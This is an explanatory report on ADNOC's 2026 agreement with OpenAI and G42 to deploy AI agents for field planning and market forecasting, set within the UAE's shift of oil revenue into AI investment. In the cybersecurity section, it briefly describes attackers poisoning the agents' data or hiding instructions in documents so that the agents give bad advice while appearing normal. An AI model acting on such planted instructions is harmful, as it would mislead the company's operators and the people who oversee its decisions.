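# The ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 agreement and the UAE's move from oil to AI investment

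## The companies, the funds and the plan to replace oil income

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf. Abu Dhabi, the largest, holds nearly all of the country's oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's president. Since 2017 the government has tried to build an artificial intelligence (AI) industry that can earn money when oil earns less. On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) signed an agreement with the American company OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, according to Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*. The deal runs for several years. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reported that ADNOC calls itself the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build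 and manage AI agents.

### Who owns and runs what

ADNOC belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and Sheikh Mohamed chairs its board. Sultan Al Jaber has run the company since 2016 and has also been the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology since 2020. He decides what technology ADNOC buys, and as minister he wants the country to make more of that technology.

G42 is the main Emirati company that makes AI. The state fund Mubadala backed its founding in 2018, and by late 2025 it employed more than 23,000 people, according to eNCA's *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy*. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, and its chief executive is Peng Xiao. Much of the group's work happens in subsidiaries, and TRENDS MENA's *GITEX25* (2025) lists ten of them. One is Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. G42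 owns most of it, and in 2025 it had 29 data centres in the UAE, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. Another is AIQ, which makes AI software for the oil and gas industry. ADNOC owns part of AIQ, so it and G42 were partners well before OpenAI arrived.

Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. Gulf governments finance such funds mainly with unspent oil and gas income. The fund buys shares, whole companies or infrastructure, often abroad, and the state can later use the returns to cover part of its spending. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, became Mubadala's chairman in 2023. Mubadala was investing in computing before the present boom. In the 2000s it put a large sum into the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). In 2024 Mubadala and G42 launched MGX,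 a company that invests in AI and the data centres behind it. Tahnoon became chairman of MGX as well.

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is the only party to the November agreement from outside Abu Dhabi. A non-profit foundation controls it, and Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

Tahnoon chairs both G42, which sells AI, and the company that invests in AI. Al Jaber runs ADNOC, which brings in the oil money and now spends some of it on AI. Both men answer to the president. ADNOC is a state company, and G42 is backed by a state fund and chaired by the president's brother, so a sale to ADNOC is weaker evidence of G42's appeal on the open market than a contract with an unconnected oil company would be.

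### Agents, compute and gigawatts

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent can look up data, run other software, check the results and choose what to do next. At an oil company, an agent investigating a pressure drop in a well might pull the sensor readings, compare them with the maintenance records and draft a work order for an engineer to approve.

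All of this takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Developers need it to train a model and again every time somebody uses one. An agent working through fifty steps uses far more than a chatbot giving a single reply. Soliman compares compute with oil, as an input to almost everything else, but points out that compute comes in grades. Training the best models requires the most advanced chips, fast links between them and a large, steady supply of power, and few countries or firms can assemble all three.

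Tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads or writes, are a common measure of what compute produces. In February 2026 G42 was planning a computing centre in the UAE that could produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day, according to *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems* (Essaid, 2026).

Data centre companies usually measure a site by the power it can draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site drawing one gigawatt continuously would use nearly nine terawatt-hours a year. Khazna is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned size of five gigawatts.

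### How much still comes from oil and gas

How much the UAE relies on oil depends on whether one counts output or public revenue. Oil activity made up 20.8% of the country's real gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2026, according to the official statistics in Al Bayan's *اقتصاد الإمارات يصل إلى 961.9 مليار درهم خلال النصف الأول* (2026). Cabral (2026), in *UAE economy grew in first half of 2026*, credited the non-oil sector with most of the growth in that period, which included a war with Iran.

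The non-oil share was 78.1% a year earlier, and most of the increase since then came from a fall in oil output rather than from diversification. Non-oil activity grew by 1.8% while the whole economy grew by 0.4%, which implies that oil output shrank by nearly 5%. If oil output had held steady, the non-oil share would have reached only about 78.4%. The war also hurt the non-oil economy, which contracted by 1.1% in the second quarter as tourism, transport and trade suffered. These are preliminary estimates, and the statistics office plans to publish a revised series in early 2027.

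Trade, finance, construction and manufacturing, not AI, are the largest parts of the other four-fifths. Information and communications, the category closest to AI, grew by 7.3%, but it also includes ordinary telephone and internet services.

Public revenue depends much more heavily on oil. The figures below come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s yearly review, *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), and cover the federal government and all seven emirates. The shares are calculated from the IMF's amounts.

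| Year | Oil and gas revenue (billion dirhams) | Total public revenue (billion dirhams) | Oil and gas share | Average export price of crude (dollars a barrel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 299.8 | 564.4 | 53% | 79.9 |
| 2025 (projection) | 260.8 | 592.9 | 44% | 69.5 |
| 2026 (projection) | 248.7 | 601.9 | 41% | 66.3 |
| 2030 (projection) | 255.1 | 800.2 | 32% | 68.0 |

Oil supplies a fifth of output but half of government revenue because the state owns the oil and keeps much of the profit, while it taxes other businesses lightly and only recently began to tax most corporate profits. Without oil revenue, and excluding the sovereign funds' earnings, the 2024 budget would have had a deficit equal to 17.1% of the non-oil economy. With oil revenue, it had a surplus of 130.1 billion dirhams (about $35 billion), and surpluses like this give Gulf states money to invest. IMF staff calculated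 that the budget would have balanced at an oil price of $48 a barrel, far below the actual price.

The staff made their projections before the Iran war and before the UAE left OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. In July 2026 the IMF still expected a surplus for the year because of favourable oil revenues and cautious budgeting, according to Middle East Insurance Review (2026). The share for 2026 may therefore be higher than 41%.

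Oil also matters more to Abu Dhabi than to the UAE as a whole, because Dubai and the other emirates produce little of it. According to Abu Dhabi's statistics office, oil and gas made up somewhat less than half of the emirate's output in 2024.

### From the 2017 strategy to the 2025 partnership

In 2017 the UAE became the second country, after Canada, to publish a national AI strategy, and it appointed the world's first minister for AI. G42 was founded in 2018. In 2019 Abu Dhabi opened a university devoted to AI, named after Sheikh Mohamed. In 2024 the state launched MGX, a company created solely to invest in AI on a large scale, at home and abroad.

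In May 2025 US President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced an AI partnership built around a joint data centre campus. Around the same time, the White House eased its limits on selling the American company Nvidia's most powerful chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The BBC reported that the UAE had scaled back some Chinese-backed projects and bought less equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Soliman told the BBC that the American deals in the Gulf were "more about China than about the Gulf".

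### The official case for AI

The plan to replace oil income is based on the expectation that world demand for oil will eventually fall. Soliman writes that the revenue and influence from crude "are already beginning to diminish". The IMF's projections partly support this. Its staff expected the UAE to pump about a third more oil in 2030 than in 2025 but collect slightly less revenue from it.

If oil income will not last, the government should use it now to buy assets that will earn money later. This is the usual reason for having a sovereign wealth fund, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer AI to ports or farmland. A fund that wanted only a safe income could spread its money across many kinds of assets.

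The UAE chose AI because AI developers need a great deal of capital and electricity, and the country has both. In many countries a shortage of power holds up new data centres. The UAE can build power stations quickly, with oil, gas and year-round sun to run them, and its ruling families can commit billions without having to win a vote, as eNCA's report points out. Soliman adds that the country lies between Europe, Asia and Africa, which shortens the distance data must travel. Soliman also sees a political motive, because a state that could offer its partners both cheap oil and large-scale computing would have more bargaining power than one that offered only oil.

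Claims about the campus's reach are imprecise. Khazna's chief strategy officer, Johan Nilerud, told the news agency AFP that the Abu Dhabi campus would serve up to four billion people within 3,200 kilometres. Xiao also speaks of nearly four billion people, but in Aletihad (2026) he describes markets "from Singapore to Milan", and both cities are well outside Nilerud's radius. Both figures are estimates of how many people the campus could reach, not how many customers it has.

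Capital and energy also don't guarantee the UAE the chips and skilled people it needs. Abu Dhabi owned its oil, but it has to buy its chips from American companies, with the US government's permission, and replace them as they age. Skilled people are scarce. In 2025 the Gulf had yet to produce an AI company as well known as OpenAI or China's DeepSeek. Baghdad Gherras, who founded an AI start-up in the UAE, told the BBC that a population of just over ten million limits how large a research community the country can build. Jean-François Gagné, a professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that everyone is betting on different companies and "some will lose and some will win". He doubted that anyone could yet pick the right strategy.

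Xiao took the official case furthest at the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, a week before ADNOC signed with OpenAI. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports him saying that the UAE has the opportunity to become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. That would mean using its energy at home to run chips and selling the results abroad over data cables. His claim was firmer three days later in Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة إلى تصدير الذكاء* (2026), which reports that the country is already moving from exporting energy to exporting intelligence.

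So far the evidence supports only the weaker version. The government has set no target for replacing energy exports with AI exports, and G42's announcement of the campus contains no forecast of export revenue and names no overseas customers, as EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) pointed out. The government's official target is for domestic use. In April 2026 it undertook to bring AI agents into half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

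### What a shift from oil to AI can mean

The UAE's "move from oil to AI" may mean that ADNOC uses AI to produce oil, that the state invests its oil income in AI, or that the country earns its income from AI instead of oil. Only some of these changes would make the UAE less dependent on oil.

The November agreement is about using AI to produce oil. If agents help ADNOC find faults sooner or spend less on each barrel, oil will become more profitable. That would give the state more money to invest, but it would not move the economy away from oil and could well make the budget more dependent on it.

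Mubadala and MGX invest oil income in AI. While they are buying, they depend on oil because the money comes from the oil surplus. Later, the returns could replace part of the oil income, even if the UAE never had an AI industry of its own, since a share in an American company pays the same dividend wherever its owner lives. Investment returns are still much smaller than oil income. The IMF estimates that the UAE's net income from abroad, which is largely the return on all its foreign investments minus what foreigners earn on theirs in the UAE, was $16.0 billion in 2024. Oil and gas exports brought in $122.4 billion.

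Xiao has in mind the most demanding change for the UAE, which is to earn its living from AI instead of oil. Foreign customers would have to pay for computing or AI services from Abu Dhabi year after year. Trade statistics would count those sales among services other than travel and transport, a category that also includes finance and telecommunications. The whole category earned the UAE $38.8 billion in 2024, less than a third of what oil and gas exports earned. The IMF's staff projected that it would earn $53.7 billion in 2030, compared with $123.3 billion for oil and gas. The IMF's directors praised the UAE's "rapid emergence as a global AI hub" and expected it to support growth, but the staff projected steady growth in the non-oil economy, at 4.5% or 4.6% every year to 2030.

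## What ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 agreed on 2 November 2026

### The signing and the published terms

The three companies signed at ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's yearly oil and gas conference. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince, witnessed the signing after meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman also attended the conference, which ExxonMobil and Chevron executives skipped over security fears, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026).

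The parties have not published the contract, so outsiders know it only through announcements and press reports of them. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان ويشهد توقيع اتفاقيات* (2026) carries the Abu Dhabi government's statement, which lists the parties as ADNOC, OpenAI and G42, with G42 acting through its subsidiary Inception 42. Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026) quotes from a short statement that ADNOC posted on X. Under the agreement, ADNOC will build AI into its operations to better coordinate its operating, investment and commercial decisions. OpenAI provides the models and the agent platform, and G42 provides the computing.

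Neither statement gives the agreement's exact length. Stanciuc reported that the companies also did not disclose its value or when the system will start work. Without a price, outsiders cannot tell whether ADNOC has bought a system for the whole company or a trial that it may later extend. The method of payment is just as important, because OpenAI would have a much stronger reason to make the agents work well if it earned a share of the savings than if it collected a fixed fee.

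ADNOC claims to be the first energy company on OpenAI Frontier, a platform that OpenAI launched only in February 2026. The claim applies only to that platform. Two years before signing this agreement, ADNOC had already announced an AI system that used OpenAI's models.

ADNOC's agreement was one of four that OpenAI made in Abu Dhabi that day. The emirate's government and OpenAI launched a project to put a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help officials check routine applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each check to the rule behind it, and they still make the final decision. A first pilot, on food imports, is already running, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mubadala signed an agreement with OpenAI and Inception 42 to use AI to analyse investments and find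 opportunities and risks. Inception 42 and OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education in the UAE.

### How the system would work

The system starts with ADNOC's own records. They cover decades and include data on several stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities, according to EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026). An oil company's records usually include seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map buried rock, measurements from inside wells, production histories and maintenance logs. Different departments collected them for different purposes, often in different formats. Before any agent can compare a reservoir with the pipeline that serves it, somebody has to make sure both sets of records use the same names, units and dates.

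OpenAI's GPT models then work on these data. A general model has learned a good deal of petroleum engineering from text, but it has no information about a particular ADNOC well until it receives the well's records. Software can fetch the relevant records each time someone asks a question, or developers can train a model further on the whole collection. Fetching records as needed leaves them in ADNOC's own databases, where the company can control who sees them. Further training builds patterns from the data into the model, and these are hard to remove. The two official statements do not specify which method ADNOC will use.

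A language model is also a poor tool for calculating how oil, gas and water move through rock. Engineers use simulation software for that, and an agent would normally run the same software, read its output and decide what to try next. The quality of its advice would therefore depend on the simulator and the data as well as the model.

ADNOC will use Frontier to link agents and coordinate their work across its operations, according to Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026). If a compressor failed at a gas plant, for example, one agent could lower the production forecast, a second could work out how the shortfall affects a refinery's schedule, and a third could look for a cargo to delay. At most companies, people in separate departments do this by phone and in meetings, and the traders may hear about the failure hours after the engineers do.

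Linking agents also means that one agent's mistake can be passed on to the next. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the chain is right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. A wrong pressure reading could lead to a wrong sales decision several steps later, far from the engineer who would have recognised the error. A system like ADNOC's therefore needs checks between the steps as well as at the end.

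Frontier has had little time to be tested in heavy industry. *ADNOC Deploys OpenAI Frontier at ADIPEC* (2026), an article by the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, names HP, Oracle and Uber, which do not run oil fields or refineries, among Frontier's early customers.

Inception 42 is the local partner that integrates OpenAI's technology into the customer's business. Under the five-year agreement, OpenAI contributes its models and engineering expertise, while Inception 42 contributes AI applications and consulting services, according to the government's statement. The statement does not give the same detail for ADNOC's system, but a similar division there would leave Inception 42 with much of the slow work of connecting old databases and software to the new agents. Large software projects often run late at this stage because each connection has to be built separately.

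The models will run inside the UAE, on computing infrastructure that G42 provides. Running the trained models (inference) locally allows ADNOC's data to be processed without leaving the country. This is valuable to a state company whose reservoir data show how much oil the state has and what it costs to extract. ADNOC will still depend on OpenAI, which develops the models and decides when to replace them. The official statement places the computing "inside the UAE" but doesn't name a data centre, so the agreement doesn't prove that the new Abu Dhabi campus has a customer.

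Human review is the last step in the process. ADNOC said on X that its experts will "retain oversight of consequential decisions". The rule is sensible, but its strength depends on what ADNOC counts as consequential. Approving a new field obviously qualifies, but choosing which of forty old wells to leave out of a data set probably does not, even though that choice could change the forecast used to approve the field. Experts also need enough time and enough access to the underlying calculations to be able to reject a finished plan. If a plan takes hours to produce and weeks to check properly, managers will feel some pressure to shorten the checking.

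### Planning an oil field

ADNOC's first use for the system is what it calls field master planning. A field development plan sets out how a company will extract oil or gas over several decades and what it will build to do so. ADNOC expects the system to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months.

Such a plan begins with an estimate of how much oil there is and how easily it will flow. This estimate is always uncertain because even thousands of wells touch only a tiny part of the rock. Engineers then decide how many wells to drill, where and in what order, and whether to inject water or gas to keep up the pressure. On the surface they need pipelines, compressors and plants that separate oil from water and gas. An economic model adds up the costs and expected income, and discounts money that will arrive later.

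These choices involve trade-offs. Pumping oil faster brings in money sooner, but it can draw water into the wells and leave more oil in the ground. Every extra well costs money and may produce some oil that a neighbouring well would have produced anyway. A company can either sell its gas now or push it back underground to help produce more oil.

Stacked reservoirs add another difficulty because they often share surface equipment. For example, if two reservoirs that would each peak at 60,000 barrels a day start together, they need a plant that can process 120,000. If the second starts three years later, when the first has declined to 40,000, a plant for 100,000 is enough. The company builds a smaller plant but waits three years for the second reservoir's income. A team that plans only one reservoir cannot see this trade-off, which is a good reason to plan the whole field together, with or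 without AI.

Computers can help because there are so many possible plans. Twenty wells can be drilled in more than two quintillion different orders, not counting the choice of where to put them. Human planners use experience to pick a few sensible cases to study. Agents could set up and compare many more, and might find a combination that no single department would have proposed.

The promised saving from months to hours would apply to desk work. Agents could collect and convert records, set up simulations, run the economic analysis and write the first draft. They could not speed up a seismic survey or a test well, or make up for poor data about a field. It would still take time for government bodies and foreign partners to approve the plan, for manufacturers to make the equipment and for crews to drill. On the day of the OpenAI signing, ADNOC took the final investment decision on Ruwais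 Diyab, a project that should deliver gas from 2029, according to The Culled Criterion, which cited the state news agency. By the time a project reaches that decision, its main planning is finished, but years of work remain.

Starting a project a few months earlier can still be worth a lot of money. A project worth $1 billion today, with its future income and costs discounted at 10% a year, would be worth about $953 million if it started six months later. Faster planning would save that $47 million only if planning were causing the delay. If ADNOC were waiting for a drilling rig anyway, the saving would be close to zero.

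More frequent revision could be the larger benefit. When a plan takes months to make, a company cannot redo it each time a new well gives unexpected results or the oil price falls, so it keeps using assumptions its engineers know are out of date. A system that could rebuild the plan overnight would let ADNOC change the location of the next well before drilling it.

One detailed simulation of a large field can take hours, and a careful study needs many because the geology is uncertain. To finish a study in hours, ADNOC would have to run many simulations at once or use a faster approximation, usually a model trained on earlier simulations. Such approximations work best on cases similar to those they were trained on and are less reliable for unusual new designs, where planners hope to find improvements. Neither ADNOC's post nor the government's statement explains how the system will handle this.

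The time saving is so far only expected, and ADNOC has not named a field where it has measured one. A fair test would be to give the system only the data that engineers had on an existing field in, say, 2010, let it write a plan, and compare that plan with the one ADNOC followed and with what the field then produced. Speed would be easy to measure, but the quality of the plan would be harder to judge because nobody knows exactly what the field would have produced under a different plan. A forecast of production under the real plan, however, can be checked against the record.

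### Putting a value on oil underground

The second use would add market forecasts to these decisions. ADNOC wants agents to continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins before the oil comes out of the ground. The agents would then estimate how a decision at one stage affects the others, across production, processing, refining, transport, sales and trading. B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), which cites ADNOC's press release, reports that the tools will assess the consequences of operating decisions and new opportunities across the business.

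Oil companies normally do some of this. Their planners use mathematical models to match crude oil with refineries, and their traders watch prices all day. But field engineers often work with one long-term price per barrel, set by the finance department, even though a barrel's actual value depends on its quality, its location and what refiners want that month. Crude with little sulphur, for instance, usually sells for more because it is easier to turn into clean fuel. ADNOC hopes to make more money by giving its engineers the same market information as its traders.

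Suppose ADNOC can export a barrel of crude for $70 or spend $6 refining it into products worth $80. Refining leaves $74, which is $4 more than exporting. If the price of the products falls by $5, exporting earns $1 more. A linked system could detect the change, then check whether the export terminal had room and whether a customer had already paid for the refined fuel. It could also recommend producing more of whichever crude was earning the most, if the wells and pipelines allowed it.

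Deciding when to produce is more speculative. Suppose a barrel costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, which leaves $60 today. If the agents expect a price of $75 next year, the barrel would leave $65 then, worth about $59 today at a discount rate of 10%, so producing now is slightly better. Waiting is better only if they expect a price above $76, and oil prices routinely move by more than a dollar in a day.

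The example overstates the case for waiting. A barrel that a company leaves in the ground this year does not always become an extra barrel next year, because the wells and pipelines may already be running at capacity. It may come out only at the end of the field's life, decades later, when discounting has removed most of its value.

The plan is therefore more believable where it involves coordinating decisions that depend on known facts. The system can track which tanks are full, which refinery is under repair and which ship is late, and use that information faster than a chain of people can. It has no such advantage in predicting next year's oil price, because other traders can buy similar models and today's price already reflects much of what they expect. ADNOC would benefit more reliably from the agents if it treated their price forecasts as a range and looked for decisions that made sense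 across the whole range.

The UAE's departure from OPEC makes this second use more practical. As a member, the country had to fit its output to a quota agreed with other exporters. The government now has more freedom to raise or cut production for commercial reasons, so information about when best to produce is more valuable to ADNOC.

### Cybersecurity and training

A system that covers everything from the wells to the trading desk is an attractive target for attackers. In 2012 attackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. An attacker who got into ADNOC's agents might be able to read confidential data from many departments in one place. A subtler attack would change the data the agents read, or hide instructions in a document, so that the agents gave bad advice while appearing to work normally.

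The agreement includes cybersecurity work through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defending critical infrastructure. The parties have not announced which ADNOC systems the programme will cover. The most sensitive systems are those that control valves, pumps and emergency shutdowns. An agent that can only read data from these systems and advise an operator is much safer than one that can send them commands. It is unclear from the public statements which kind ADNOC will allow.

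ADNOC will also train employees under the agreement. It had already introduced ChatGPT Enterprise, the company version of OpenAI's chatbot, to more than 40,000 of them, EconoTimes reported, citing Gulf News. That is the number of employees with access, not the number who use it for important work. Still, employees who know how the chatbot behaves, including that it can present errors confidently, are better prepared to supervise agents.

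### ADNOC's record with AI

ADNOC has announced a large AI project around ADIPEC three years running. In November 2024 it announced ENERGYai, a system in which AI agents analyse seismic data, look for ways to save energy and monitor industrial processes as they run, according to the launch announcement on Zawya. AIQ, which ADNOC partly owns, developed ENERGYai with G42 and Microsoft, and the system already included OpenAI models.

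AIQ then won a three-year, $340 million contract to put ENERGYai and other AI tools into ADNOC's upstream business, which finds and produces oil and gas. The plan was to have five working agents for underground geology and reservoirs by the middle of 2025, test them at several sites and then extend them to thousands more wells. By the end of the contract, AIQ planned to reach all of ADNOC's producing fields, which number more than 28, according to JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The company statement in NS Energy describes the contract as a move from a successful proof of concept to full deployment. ADNOC therefore had some evidence from its own trial before it spent the money, although the statement comes from the seller, which had an interest in calling the trial a success.

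The AIQ contract averages about $113 million a year, which gives some idea of what ADNOC will pay for such work. It is a poor guide to the price of the OpenAI agreement, however, because the AIQ contract covers several products and a large installation programme. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Planned Three Uses for OpenAI Models in ENERGYai Program* (2026) pointed out that the announcement also did not identify the OpenAI models.

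On 2 November 2025, a year before the OpenAI signing, ADNOC and Microsoft agreed to develop AI agents and use them across ADNOC's business to work more efficiently and keep emissions down. Under the same agreement, Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, and XRG, ADNOC's international investment company, were to provide energy and infrastructure for Microsoft's growing data centres (Masdar, 2025). At about the same time, ADNOC introduced another AI platform, AiPSO. It was meant to work alongside ENERGYai on safety and efficiency, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* (2025), which also reported agreements to inspect gas facilities with robots.

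The new agreement adds to these systems. ADNOC says it complements ENERGYai, and The Culled Criterion interprets Frontier as a layer that would connect ENERGYai's models of reservoirs and equipment with the commercial side of the business. That is a reasonable way to build on earlier work. But ADNOC had already promised, with Microsoft, to put agents across its whole business, and the official statement of November 2026 contains no results from that project. If ADNOC now needs another platform to link its agents, the earlier projects evidently did not connect the whole company on their own.

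Sultan Al Jaber told the opening session of ADIPEC in 2025 that ADNOC was using AI in more than 200 ways and that this was helping to halve unplanned shutdowns, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). The table compares these figures with the main targets for ENERGYai and the new system.

| Claim | Status when announced | Who supplied the figure | Baseline |
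|---|---|---|---|
| Five ENERGYai agents by mid-2025 | Target | AIQ and ADNOC | Does not apply |
| More than 200 uses of AI | Count, November 2025 | Al Jaber | No earlier count in Bloomberg's account |
| Unplanned shutdowns down by half | Result, November 2025 | Al Jaber | No starting year in Bloomberg's account |
| Field plans in hours | Expectation, November 2026 | ADNOC | "Months", with no named field |

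The shutdown figure is the only one that describes a benefit ADNOC has already had. It is plausible because pumps and compressors often vibrate or heat up before they fail, and software that monitors thousands of sensors can spot the change earlier than a person can. Engineers can then repair the machine during a planned stop, which saves money because a sudden failure can damage other equipment and halt a whole plant.

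It is still unclear how much of the fall in unplanned shutdowns is due to AI. If the baseline was an unusually bad year, shutdowns would probably have fallen anyway. New equipment or better maintenance could also explain part of the change, and Al Jaber claimed only that AI was helping. When sudden failures become planned repairs, total lost time falls by less than the number of unplanned shutdowns. ADNOC could settle much of this by publishing each plant's hours of lost production before and after it introduced the software, along with the hours for plants that did not yet have it.

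The count of 200 uses is much weaker evidence, because a tool that summarises invoices would add as much to the total as one that forecasts the output of an entire field.

### What more efficient oil production would mean

Al Jaber presented the agreement as more than a way to save time, saying of AI's next stage, "It is making possible what was previously beyond reach." According to ADNOC, the agents will find value that separate departments miss, because no person can keep track of an entire field and its markets at once. Altman said more broadly that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world".

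Even a small gain would pay for a contract as expensive as AIQ's. Raising the value of the UAE's oil and gas exports, $122.4 billion in 2024, by less than 0.1% would cover the cost, provided that most of the gain was profit. ADNOC can therefore reasonably buy several AI systems at once, even if some of them fail.

Outsiders also couldn't detect a gain that small, because the oil price can move ADNOC's income by far more in a week, as could a war or a change in output. ADNOC's published accounts would therefore not show whether the agreement had made or lost money. Only internal comparisons, such as the cost of similar wells with and without the agents' advice, could show this, and ADNOC would have to choose to publish them.

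ADNOC argues that efficient operations release less carbon per barrel, a point included in the announcements of both ENERGYai and the Microsoft agreement. This is true, since a plant that wastes less energy burns less fuel. But if output grows by a third by 2030, as IMF staff expected, emissions per barrel would have to fall by a quarter just to keep total production emissions level. Most of the carbon from oil is also released when it is burned, after ADNOC has sold it, and improving the company's operations cannot reduce those emissions.

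More broadly, ADNOC argues that the world will need oil for decades and will buy it from the lowest-cost producers. If demand shrinks, expensive producers should close first, and a company that has cut its costs can keep selling. AI is then a way for Abu Dhabi to cut costs and be among the last sellers in a declining market. That is a sound strategy for an oil company, but it gives the emirate a reason to stay in oil longer.

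The agreement gives the UAE's AI industry a large domestic customer and some difficult problems to practise on. G42 can sell computing to ADNOC, and Inception 42's engineers can learn how to fit agents into a business where mistakes are expensive. If Inception 42 later sold a version of the field-planning system to an oil company in Brazil or Norway, the UAE would be exporting AI.

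## How Gulf oil money pays for AI in the United States and at home

### From a barrel of oil to a share in an AI company

When ADNOC sells a cargo of crude, Abu Dhabi's government collects royalties and taxes, and a dividend as the company's owner. It pays the emirate's running costs from this income and can pass what is left to a sovereign wealth fund such as Mubadala, which helped found MGX. Mubadala also has older investments that pay dividends, and it can sell them to buy new ones. Some of the money it puts into AI may therefore come from oil that ADNOC pumped decades ago, and a year without an oil surplus would not necessarily stop it from investing.

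The return, and the control that comes with it, depend on what the fund buys.

| Purchase | Example | How it earns money | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake in an AI developer | Anthropic, OpenAI | Rise in the share price | Little |
| Share in an infrastructure fund | AI Infrastructure Partnership | Rent and resale profits, after interest and fees | Shared with the other partners |
| Large direct stake in a data centre company | Aligned Data Centers | Rent and resale profits | A strong say in where and what to build |

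AI developers seldom pay dividends because they need the cash for computing, so an investor has to sell shares to make money. A data centre company collects rent, often under long-term contracts, which is closer to the steady income a government would want in place of oil revenue. But owning a data centre gives an investor no say over the models that its tenants train.

### Stakes in three rival developers

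MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These holdings give the UAE more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state has, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Semafor, summarizing a Bloomberg profile, reported that MGX's investment chief sees little conflict in backing all three because he expects OpenAI to lead with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. Even if he is wrong, owning all three means MGX doesn't have to pick a winner in advance.

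MGX joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion, according to Trends MENA. It invested again in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced. By February 2026 it had also bought shares from OpenAI's employees, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026). Such a purchase pays the employees and gives OpenAI no money to spend on computing. MGX then helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

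Anthropic has produced the clearest profit so far. MGX already held a stake when it co-led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. It also joined the next round, of $65 billion at $965 billion, which the Singaporean fund GIC co-led. GIC (2026) listed MGX only among the other significant investors in that round. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). MGX bought more shares in the offering. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17.

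This gain is more than the $16.0 billion the UAE earned in net income from abroad in 2024, and about a sixth of what it earned from oil and gas exports that year. But MGX can make the gain only once, while oil exports bring in money every year, and MGX has to sell its shares before anyone can spend the money.

Most of the gain probably came from shares MGX bought early, when Anthropic was much cheaper. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. A $900 million investment at that round's valuation would have gained roughly $3 billion by 19 November. To make the other $17 billion on the next round, MGX would have had to supply about $20 billion of the $65 billion raised, which is unlikely for an investor that didn't lead the round. MGX therefore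 can't expect the same return from buying at today's price.

MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round. xAI then merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which has since gone public, so MGX now holds a stake in a much broader company. According to Varghese, MGX's directors noted in October 2026 that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster.

None of these stakes gives Abu Dhabi much power over the developer. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and Musk controls SpaceX. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was considering shares with extra votes for its founders. The company's October filing included such a share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic had at first ruled out Gulf money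 on moral and national security grounds but later changed its mind. Selling shares that carry so little control makes Gulf money easier to accept.

### Data centres in America

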